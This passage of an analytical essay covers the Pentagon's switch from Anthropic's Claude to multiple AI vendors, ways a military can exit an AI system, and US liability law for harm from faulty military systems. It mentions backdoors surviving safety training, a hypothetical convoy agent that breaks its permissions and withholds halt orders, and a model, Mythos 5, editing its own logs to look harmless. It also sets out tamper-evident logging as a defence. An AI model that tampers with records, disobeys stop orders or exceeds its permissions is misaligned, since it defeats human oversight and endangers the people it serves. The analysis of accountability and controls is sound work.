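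Approval is also easy to lose. The removal order took Anthropic's products off the lists and marketplaces through which the department buys technology. If the new models had turned out worse than Claude, the department would have had to repeat at least some of the paperwork to go back.

Claude was also built into other companies' products, so contractors had to find out where they were using it, sometimes several suppliers down the chain. The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to search their systems and remove everything from Anthropic by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026).

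Users also have to adjust to a new model. Analysts who have learned where Claude tends to make mistakes must learn this again for its replacement, which may make different ones. Until then, they may trust the new model too much, as Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI tend to do. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. But he had strong reason to describe the switch as a success, and the department has published no comparison of the models' accuracy.

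The exit was gradual partly because nothing was wrong with the product, so the department could keep using Claude while it tested a replacement. A faulty system would do more harm each day until it was replaced. A convoy agent that broke its permissions once a day would do so about 220 times in an exit as long as this one. The department's supplier was also willing to help it leave, but a vendor accused of selling a dangerous product might not be.

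The government also did not cut its ties with Anthropic completely. In April, according to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, started using Anthropic's new Mythos model. This suggests that agencies may use a product despite a presidential ban if it is useful enough.

### From one vendor to eight

In May 2026 the department announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Michael promised that the department would never again be "single-threaded with any one model". He later said that relying on one model was a mistake even apart from the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors.

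Putting several models on the classified networks is probably the most useful thing the department has done to improve its ability to reject an AI system. It could now drop one without first spending months installing another.

But not all eight vendors are replacements for Claude. Oracle and Amazon Web Services mainly rent out computing, and Nvidia is best known for its chips. Rand Waldron, an Oracle vice president, told the news site Nextgov/FCW that the department wanted to replace Anthropic "with four model providers". If three of the vendors' models depend on a cloud run by another of the eight, a dispute with that company could disable all three. Michael also says the new vendors have all accepted lawful use without further limits, so switching among them would not give the department different terms.

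Having more suppliers also protects the department when a vendor decides to leave. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) compares the Anthropic dispute to an earlier one over Project Maven. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its Maven contract after its staff protested, and the department had to find others to do the work.

### Could a vendor disable a model during an operation?

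Michael's memo of 2 March, which contains the government's whole written case for the designation, warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also feared that the model might "drift" as the company gave it new data, and that it might contain hidden backdoors.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, stated in a sworn declaration that once the company hands over a model, it cannot see the department's requests, change the model or shut it down. The model does not drift, because its weights stay fixed once it is in use. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before deciding whether to install it.

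The government offered no evidence against any of this and eventually backed away from the argument. So on the public record, officials were wrong to think that Anthropic had a remote switch.

Anthropic's answer is weaker on backdoors, because a planted trigger phrase works without remote access. Anthropic argued that the department's tests would find such weaknesses, and Lin accepted this because the government did not contest it. Yet when Anthropic's own researchers planted backdoors in models, the hidden behaviour survived standard safety training, including training meant to provoke and correct it. Lin was right that the department had shown nothing against Anthropic in particular, but the government's failure to contest the claim is poor evidence that the tests work.

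A remote switch is a more realistic worry when the vendor runs its own service. OpenAI, for example, updates the filters on its cloud service, and a change could make a system start refusing requests overnight, unless unpublished terms prevent it. OpenAI would have strong commercial reasons not to do this on purpose, but a careless update could have the same effect.

Any vendor can also apply pressure slowly by withdrawing its engineers or declining to supply the next model. A copy that no longer gets updates would keep running, so the buyer would have time to find a replacement.

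### Five technical ways out

A military that wants to stop using an AI system quickly has five main options. They protect against different problems, and none repairs the harm the system has already done.

| Means of exit | Who controls it | What it does not undo |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the system | Whoever runs the servers: the military, a cloud company or the vendor | Orders already sent, and software that the model wrote |
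| Freezing an approved version | The buyer if it has its own copy, otherwise the vendor | Any fault in that version |
| Returning to an earlier version | Whoever kept a working copy | False entries in the agent's memory and in shared databases |
| Running a second model in parallel | The buyer, if its networks and contracts allow for two | The first model's past actions, and any faults that both models share |
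| Holding the weights | The buyer, within the terms of its licence | Faults that only the developer knows how to fix |

Switching the system off is technically simple if the military runs the servers, but people then have to do its work. If the convoy agent plans 1,000 missions a day and a human planner needs half an hour for each, a headquarters would need 63 planners on eight-hour shifts to do the same work. Few headquarters would keep that many after buying an agent to replace them. A headquarters could instead decide in advance which 100 missions matter most, keep seven planners, and have them practise once a month with the agent switched off.

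A model's work also remains after the military removes the model. Some contractors sell products to the military that they made with Claude's help but that no longer contain Claude. The remaining work hardly matters when the dispute is about contract terms. But if the model were misaligned, the military would need to know which code it had written, and few contracts are likely to require a record of that.

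Claude Gov was frozen by default, because a model on a military server stays the same until someone replaces it. A buyer of a cloud service has to negotiate for a frozen version, and the vendor may want to charge for keeping it running. Freezing protects against a bad update or a hostile vendor, but it doesn't correct a wrong objective that was in the model from the start, and it gives an enemy more time to study the model's weaknesses. An agent built on a frozen model can still change as its memory grows.

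Returning to an earlier version helps if an update caused the fault and the earlier version still works with the current tools and databases. Suppose an update to the convoy agent starts marking mined roads as clear, and nobody notices for ten days. Restoring the old version takes minutes, but the agent has left behind 10,000 mission records, and the restored version will treat the false ones as true. Checking them all at five minutes each would take more than 830 hours, or a week's work for about 21 people. A buyer can save most of that time by requiring the system to label every record with the version that wrote it.

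A second model takes longer to arrange but makes the other options easier to use. It has to be in regular use, since a spare left idle for a year may no longer work with the network. If the headquarters gave one mission in ten to another vendor's agent, that agent would handle 3,000 a month. If none failed, the army would have fair evidence that the agent's failure rate was below 1 in 1,000. Some staff would also know how to use it already. The army would need a second licence and a second round of testing for each update, which would be a waste for an agent that drafts memos but is probably worthwhile for a targeting system.

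Holding the model's weights gives a buyer the most independence. The vendor of a closed model can place a copy on government computers under licence. That copy will keep working if the vendor goes bankrupt or refuses to renew, though the buyer may lose the legal right to use it. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the developer cannot take back or alter a copy the buyer already has. In both cases the buyer needs its own hardware and engineers. It can retrain the model, but the people who built it will usually understand its faults better.

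Open-weight models are the easiest for a military to keep but the hardest to return. Developers usually release them free and without any warranty, so a military that downloads one and finds a fault has no seller to withhold payment from. To get a right of return, it would have to buy the model from a company that installs and supports it and promises in a contract how it will behave.

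## Who answers when a faulty system causes harm?

Suppose a driver loses a leg when the convoy agent withholds an order to halt and four trucks hit mines. The army may be able to make the vendor correct the agent or return part of the price, but none of that money goes to the driver. A villager hurt in the same explosions has no contract with anyone. Both would need someone to sue, but American law rules out several of the obvious defendants.

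### Claims against the government

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the US government for the carelessness of its employees, roughly as they could sue a private employer. Service members mostly can't use it. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the estate of a soldier who had died in a barracks fire blamed the Army for housing him in a building with a defective heating plant. The Supreme Court held that the act does not cover injuries that arise from military service. The government still relies on this rule, as in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, filed against a claim by the estate of Cameron Beck. A soldier injured in service by a faulty AI system would get military medical care and disability pay, but no damages from the army.

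A civilian injured inside the United States has a better chance of compensation, but can't sue over a "discretionary function", meaning a policy judgement that the law leaves to officials. Accepting an AI agent after 3,000 test missions instead of 30,000 would probably count as one, but ignoring a binding order to withdraw the agent probably wouldn't.

The act also excludes claims that arise in a foreign country or from combat in wartime, so the families of the people killed at the Iranian school have no claim under it, whatever part software played. The military can pay foreign civilians it has harmed, but payments for combat losses are at its discretion. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) concludes that neither domestic nor international law gives civilians a remedy for accidental harm in war.

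### The government contractor defence

The driver could still sue the vendor, whose best protection comes from the Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off the Virginia coast in 1983 but drowned inside the aircraft. His father blamed the escape hatch, which opened outward, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded $725,000 against the manufacturer, Sikorsky. By five votes to four, the Court held that state law cannot make a contractor pay for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

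1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The majority reasoned that designing a weapon involves trading safety against combat effectiveness, and that Congress had already protected officials from lawsuits over such judgements. If juries could hold the contractor liable for the same choice, the government would pay through higher prices. The warning condition is meant to stop a supplier from protecting itself by hiding what it knew.

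Justice William Brennan objected that the government's approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who never noticed the defect. He also pointed out that the defence would block claims by anyone injured, including children on the beach if the helicopter had crashed there.

In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (April 2026), the Supreme Court limited how far contractors can extend this reasoning. In 2016, a Taliban operative employed under a Fluor contract blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five people and badly injuring Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted him. The Army blamed Fluor's poor supervision. Lower courts dismissed Hencely's suit because it arose from wartime operations, but the Supreme Court revived it by six votes to three, holding that a contractor can't claim the military's protection for conduct that the military neither ordered nor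 authorised.

### Applying the conditions to a commercial model

A model that the vendor designed for the public does not fit the first condition well. In *Boyle*, the justices described an officer who orders stock helicopters by model number. The government has no real interest in which way the helicopters' hatches open, so the defence would not apply. The justices also imagined a contract that specifies an air conditioner's cooling capacity but not how to build it. The manufacturer could meet that contract and still add a safety feature that state law required. *Hencely* repeats both examples. A chatbot licensed on ordinary terms resembles the stock helicopter, and an agent that must report 97% of dangers resembles the air conditioner.

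By contrast, if the department had a model altered and specified that it must hardly ever refuse, and someone died because it did not refuse, the vendor could argue that the government had chosen that feature. The vendor would not lose this defence just because its own engineers proposed the design, since the majority in *Boyle* rejected a rule that would have penalised contractors for helping with the design. The joint refinement of models described in the frontier-AI contracts could therefore strengthen the vendors' position, provided that an official approved reasonably precise specifications.

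If the convoy agent acted outside its written permissions, it did not conform, and the vendor loses the defence. The breach that lets a buyer reject the system therefore also helps an injured soldier sue. But if the agent missed a mine while still meeting its 97% reporting requirement, the vendor would keep the defence.

Vendors usually know more than the buyer about how their models fail, so they have more to disclose. A frank system card could satisfy the warning condition. But the condition covers only dangers the vendor knew about, so a vendor that tests less has less to report.

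A vendor that loses this defence could still win the case, because the driver would have to prove under state law that the vendor was careless or the product defective, and that this caused the injury. Boyle's father had also claimed that Sikorsky botched a repair to the flight controls. An appeals court rejected that claim because he had not shown that Sikorsky's work, rather than the Navy's, caused the malfunction. If a brigade had fine-tuned its agent, the vendor could make the same argument.

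The table gives the general position.

| Injured person | Claim against the US government | Claim against the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Service member on duty | *Feres* bars it | Possible, unless the contractor defence applies |
| Civilian in the United States | Possible for carelessness, but not for policy judgements | Possible, unless the contractor defence applies |
| Civilian abroad | The Tort Claims Act excludes it | Uncertain, especially if an officer approved the strike |

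The last entry is uncertain because *Hencely* leaves room for a vendor to argue that a lawsuit challenges the military's own decision. A vendor whose agent withholds a commander's order resembles Fluor, which allegedly ignored its instructions. The resemblance is weaker when a program recommends a target and an officer approves the strike. A vendor may therefore face more legal risk when its product acts against soldiers than when it misidentifies a school.

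Lawyers disagree about how much protection contractors still have. Crootof, a law professor, writes that military contractors are in effect shielded from product liability, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the losses from defects. Koesters and Lemons, who advise contractors and expect plenty of litigation, argue in *The Dual-Use AI Boom* that all three *Boyle* conditions are harder to meet for AI. The law firm Miller Chevalier also considers contractors' defences weaker after the ruling, in *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability in Hencely* (2026). No court appears to have decided how *Boyle* applies to an AI model. Judging by the justices' own examples, Koesters and Lemons seem closer to right about off-the-shelf models, and Crootof may be right about custom ones.

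It may also be hard to identify the right defendant. Skubisz-Gonzalez (2025), in *Has the law of products liability kept up with current military contractor*, discusses the Army's mixed-reality headset, a project worth up to $21.88 billion. Microsoft built the hardware, and in 2025 Anduril took over the contract and the software. If the combined system fails in the field, each company can blame the other. The Army judged the headset by whether soldiers accepted it, but a 2022 audit found that the product description contained no measure of acceptance, so it is doubtful that anyone approved precise specifications.

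### When the vendor's assurances were false

The government has a stronger remedy if a vendor lied. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A whistleblower can bring the case on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

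So far, the technology cases have mostly concerned security. The law firm Freshfields describes a steady run of settlements in 2025 with companies that accepted cybersecurity requirements but didn't do the work to meet them. Koesters and Lemons expect legal claims about AI to follow, including over a model's accuracy, how often it invents answers, or the human checks around it. A vendor may also have to certify details about its supply chain that it can't fully verify, because a model's training data and borrowed software come from so many places.

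Suppose the convoy agent's vendor hid a test in which the agent disobeyed stop orders, and a court found the $12 million product worthless. The company could owe $36 million, and an engineer who reported the hidden test might receive $5.4 million to $10.8 million of it. A reward that large gives staff a strong reason to report what a vendor has a commercial reason to hide. It wouldn't help if the vendor had honestly missed the fault, and the injured driver would get none of the money.

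### Unusually hazardous work

Some work could cause losses too large for any insurer to cover. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the government promise to reimburse contractors for claims that arise from "unusually hazardous or nuclear" risks and exceed their insurance. The contract has to define the risk, and a senior official has to approve the promise. The promise generally doesn't cover wilful misconduct by the company's leaders. Contractors have traditionally sought this protection for things like explosives and missile fuel.

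An indemnity is better for the victim than the contractor defence, because the vendor pays the victim and the government reimburses the vendor, whereas under the defence the victim gets nothing from the vendor. In *Boyle*, Brennan listed several bills, going back to 1979, that would have indemnified contractors more generally. Congress had passed none of them.

An AI vendor might ask for an indemnity before connecting a model to weapons. The department would then have to decide whether misalignment is an unusually hazardous risk. That would be awkward for officials who had just called the model safe enough to use. The published frontier-model agreements are so heavily redacted that it is unclear whether any of them includes an indemnity.

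### The USS John S. McCain

The destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait before dawn on 21 August 2017. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. The accident shows how blame can fall on the people at the controls, although the ship's navigation system, built by Northrop Grumman, was not AI.

The Second Circuit's *In the Matter of Energetic Tank, Inc* (2024) reconstructs the last three and a half minutes. The captain ordered the crew to move control of the ship's speed from one touchscreen station to the next. The crew moved control of only the left propeller, and accidentally transferred the steering as well. The rudders returned to neutral and the ship began turning towards the tanker. Sailors then pressed an emergency button that they thought would send the steering to a station at the stern, but it gave control to whichever station it was pressed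 at, so steering control jumped between stations. When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, only the left propeller slowed, which made the ship turn more sharply.

The Navy dismissed the ship's top officers and at first blamed the crew. Its investigators also found that operators had never been clearly told about the system's "known vulnerabilities", according to PassageMaker. Two years after the collision, the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, concluded in *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* that the probable cause was poor oversight by the Navy, which led to inadequate training and procedures. The board also found that the design of the touchscreen controls had made the crew's errors more likely.

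A Navy spokesman still maintained that the navigation system had not played a major role, gCaptain reported. Northrop Grumman defended its product, and the Navy chose the company to install the improved version. That version brings back physical throttles, which the Navy planned to fit to 32 existing destroyers.

In the lawsuits, the trial court found the Navy 80% at fault and the tanker's owner, Energetic Tank, 20%. The two sides had agreed that the destroyer suffered $185 million in damage and the tanker $442,445. After the two claims were offset, the company owed the government about $36.6 million. Forty-one sailors or their representatives also claimed damages from the company, which could not recover any of those damages from the Navy, even though the Navy was mostly at fault. Energetic Tank (2024) asked the Supreme Court to stop courts from extending *Feres* to such claims, but the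 justices declined to hear the case in May 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Energetic Tank, Inc. v. United States*. Northrop Grumman is not among the named parties.

If the sailors had sued Northrop Grumman, *Boyle* might have protected it. The emergency button did what its designers intended, so the system may well have conformed to its specifications. The third condition only requires the supplier to warn the government, so the company could have met it by telling a Navy office about a danger that the sailors never heard of.

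### Decisions made years before the accident

*Machine Failing*, a study by the political scientist Ding (2024), argues that this pattern is common. It covers the McCain collision, the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, and the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. In each case, contractors developed the software in a fixed sequence, from requirements to design to testing, and heard from operators mainly at the end, when it was too late or too expensive to change the basic design.

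The crew of the Vincennes reported that the airliner was descending when it was climbing. Matt Jaffe, an engineer with the contractor RCA, had argued in the 1970s for a display that showed how quickly an aircraft's altitude was changing. He lost the argument, so operators had to compare successive readings and calculate the change themselves during combat. The Pentagon's 153-page report on the shootdown refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. Ding notes that the officers on such inquiries often prefer not to implicate senior procurement officials.

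Ding contrasts the accidents with the 2021 Kabul airlift, which used planning software from Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that develops programs in short cycles with constant feedback from users. When the number of flights overloaded the software, the unit's engineers fixed the problem within 12 hours. This is only one mission, and all of Ding's cases are American. The accidents also had other causes, including tired or poorly trained crews. But Ding makes a good case that investigators should look at how a military bought its software as well as who was using it.

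Ding's conclusion complicates a right of return, which works best when the buyer fixes its requirements early. A sensible compromise would be to fix the limits that must never change, such as the convoy agent's permissions and stopping time, and let operators help reshape the other requirements throughout development.

### What accountability would need

Investigators first need a reliable record. The crew of the tanker in the McCain collision falsified its logs, including by inventing a lookout. But a black box had recorded the sound on the bridge, and both sides accepted the transcript. An AI agent's logs need similar protection from tampering by the vendor, the unit and the agent itself. Mythos 5, for example, edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

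One method uses cryptographic fingerprints, like those that could help an auditor check a vendor's training, and links each record to the one before it. Software outside the agent calculates a fingerprint *h* for record *i* from that record and the previous fingerprint, using a function *H*:

*h*<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, record<sub>*i*</sub>)

If the vendor rewrites record 500 out of 1,000, the fingerprints from 500 onwards no longer match. The system sends the latest fingerprint every hour to an inspector outside the unit, so nobody can secretly alter anything older than an hour. Matching fingerprints can't show that a record was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything. The contract should therefore list what the software must log, including the model version, the data it used, its proposal, and how long the operator took to approve it.

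Incident reports should cover workarounds as well as accidents. Before the collision, sailors regularly disabled the McCain's touchscreens to avoid moving the rudder by mistake. The captain preferred a backup mode because the system kept crashing, but that mode let one station take over steering from another. He had complained, and a technician was due to repair the system when the ship reached Singapore. The Navy surveyed crews across the fleet only after the collision, and found that they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. Collecting reports of workarounds could have revealed this earlier. For an AI agent, such reports might show that half the brigades had stopped using the agent's route suggestions at night.

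A named official should also sign for the system's acceptance and list the tests they relied on, the faults they knew about and any requirement that someone else waived. Whoever waived a test should sign for that decision, or the accepting official could become a scapegoat, much as the McCain's officers did. The military has to keep the record after these people change posts, because nine years passed between the announcement of the ship's navigation contract and the collision.

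None of this would compensate civilians. Crootof accepts that war crimes should require wilful conduct, but argues that this leaves accidents uncovered, and wants ways to compensate the people harmed. *War Torts, Autonomous Weapon Systems, and Liability* proposes a limited form of strict liability, which makes someone pay without proof that they were careless. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, reject strict liability as the solution. But they are writing about criminal responsibility, and paying a victim without proof of fault is much easier to justify than punishing a soldier without it.

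A claims office that pays fixed amounts seems the most practical way to compensate people. Congress set up a similar program in 1990 for people with certain cancers who had lived downwind of nuclear tests in Nevada, and they did not have to prove negligence. For AI, a claimant might have to show only an injury and a good reason to think a military system contributed to it. Investigators with security clearances would then check the system's logs. Citizens wrongly put under surveillance would also need to be notified, since they may never find out otherwise.

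From 2022 the US Defense Department hired about 166 people to work on reducing civilian harm, but Crootof reports that it has since eliminated those posts. A study of more than 2,000 incidents had found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. These staff might have noticed if a targeting system kept making the same kind of mistake.

### Suppliers and secrets

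The majority in *Boyle* expected contractors facing lawsuits to raise their prices or refuse the work. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that contractors were preparing to rethink risk and pricing after *Hencely*. Start-ups are most at risk from such lawsuits, as they are from refund terms.

But the injury has a cost no matter who pays for it. If the convoy agent had a 1% chance of causing $20 million in injuries, the vendor would need to add about $200,000 to its $12 million price, or less than 2%. The government could also agree to cover everything above the first $5 million, which would cut the vendor's expected cost to $50,000 while leaving it a reason to prevent accidents. In 2008 the department also warned contractors that they should not expect to avoid responsibility for their own actions by relying on the government's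 immunity.

Secrecy is a harder problem. In his dissent in *Hencely*, Justice Samuel Alito warned that Fluor might demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders to blame the military for the attack. A lawsuit over a targeting model could expose how it chooses targets, which would help an enemy. Secrecy also hurts claimants. Skubisz-Gonzalez points out that they may lack the information to identify what injured them or which company to sue. A claims office with cleared staff could examine the evidence without publishing it. It would probably pay less than a jury, and because the government would run it, claimants would need a right of appeal to an independent judge.
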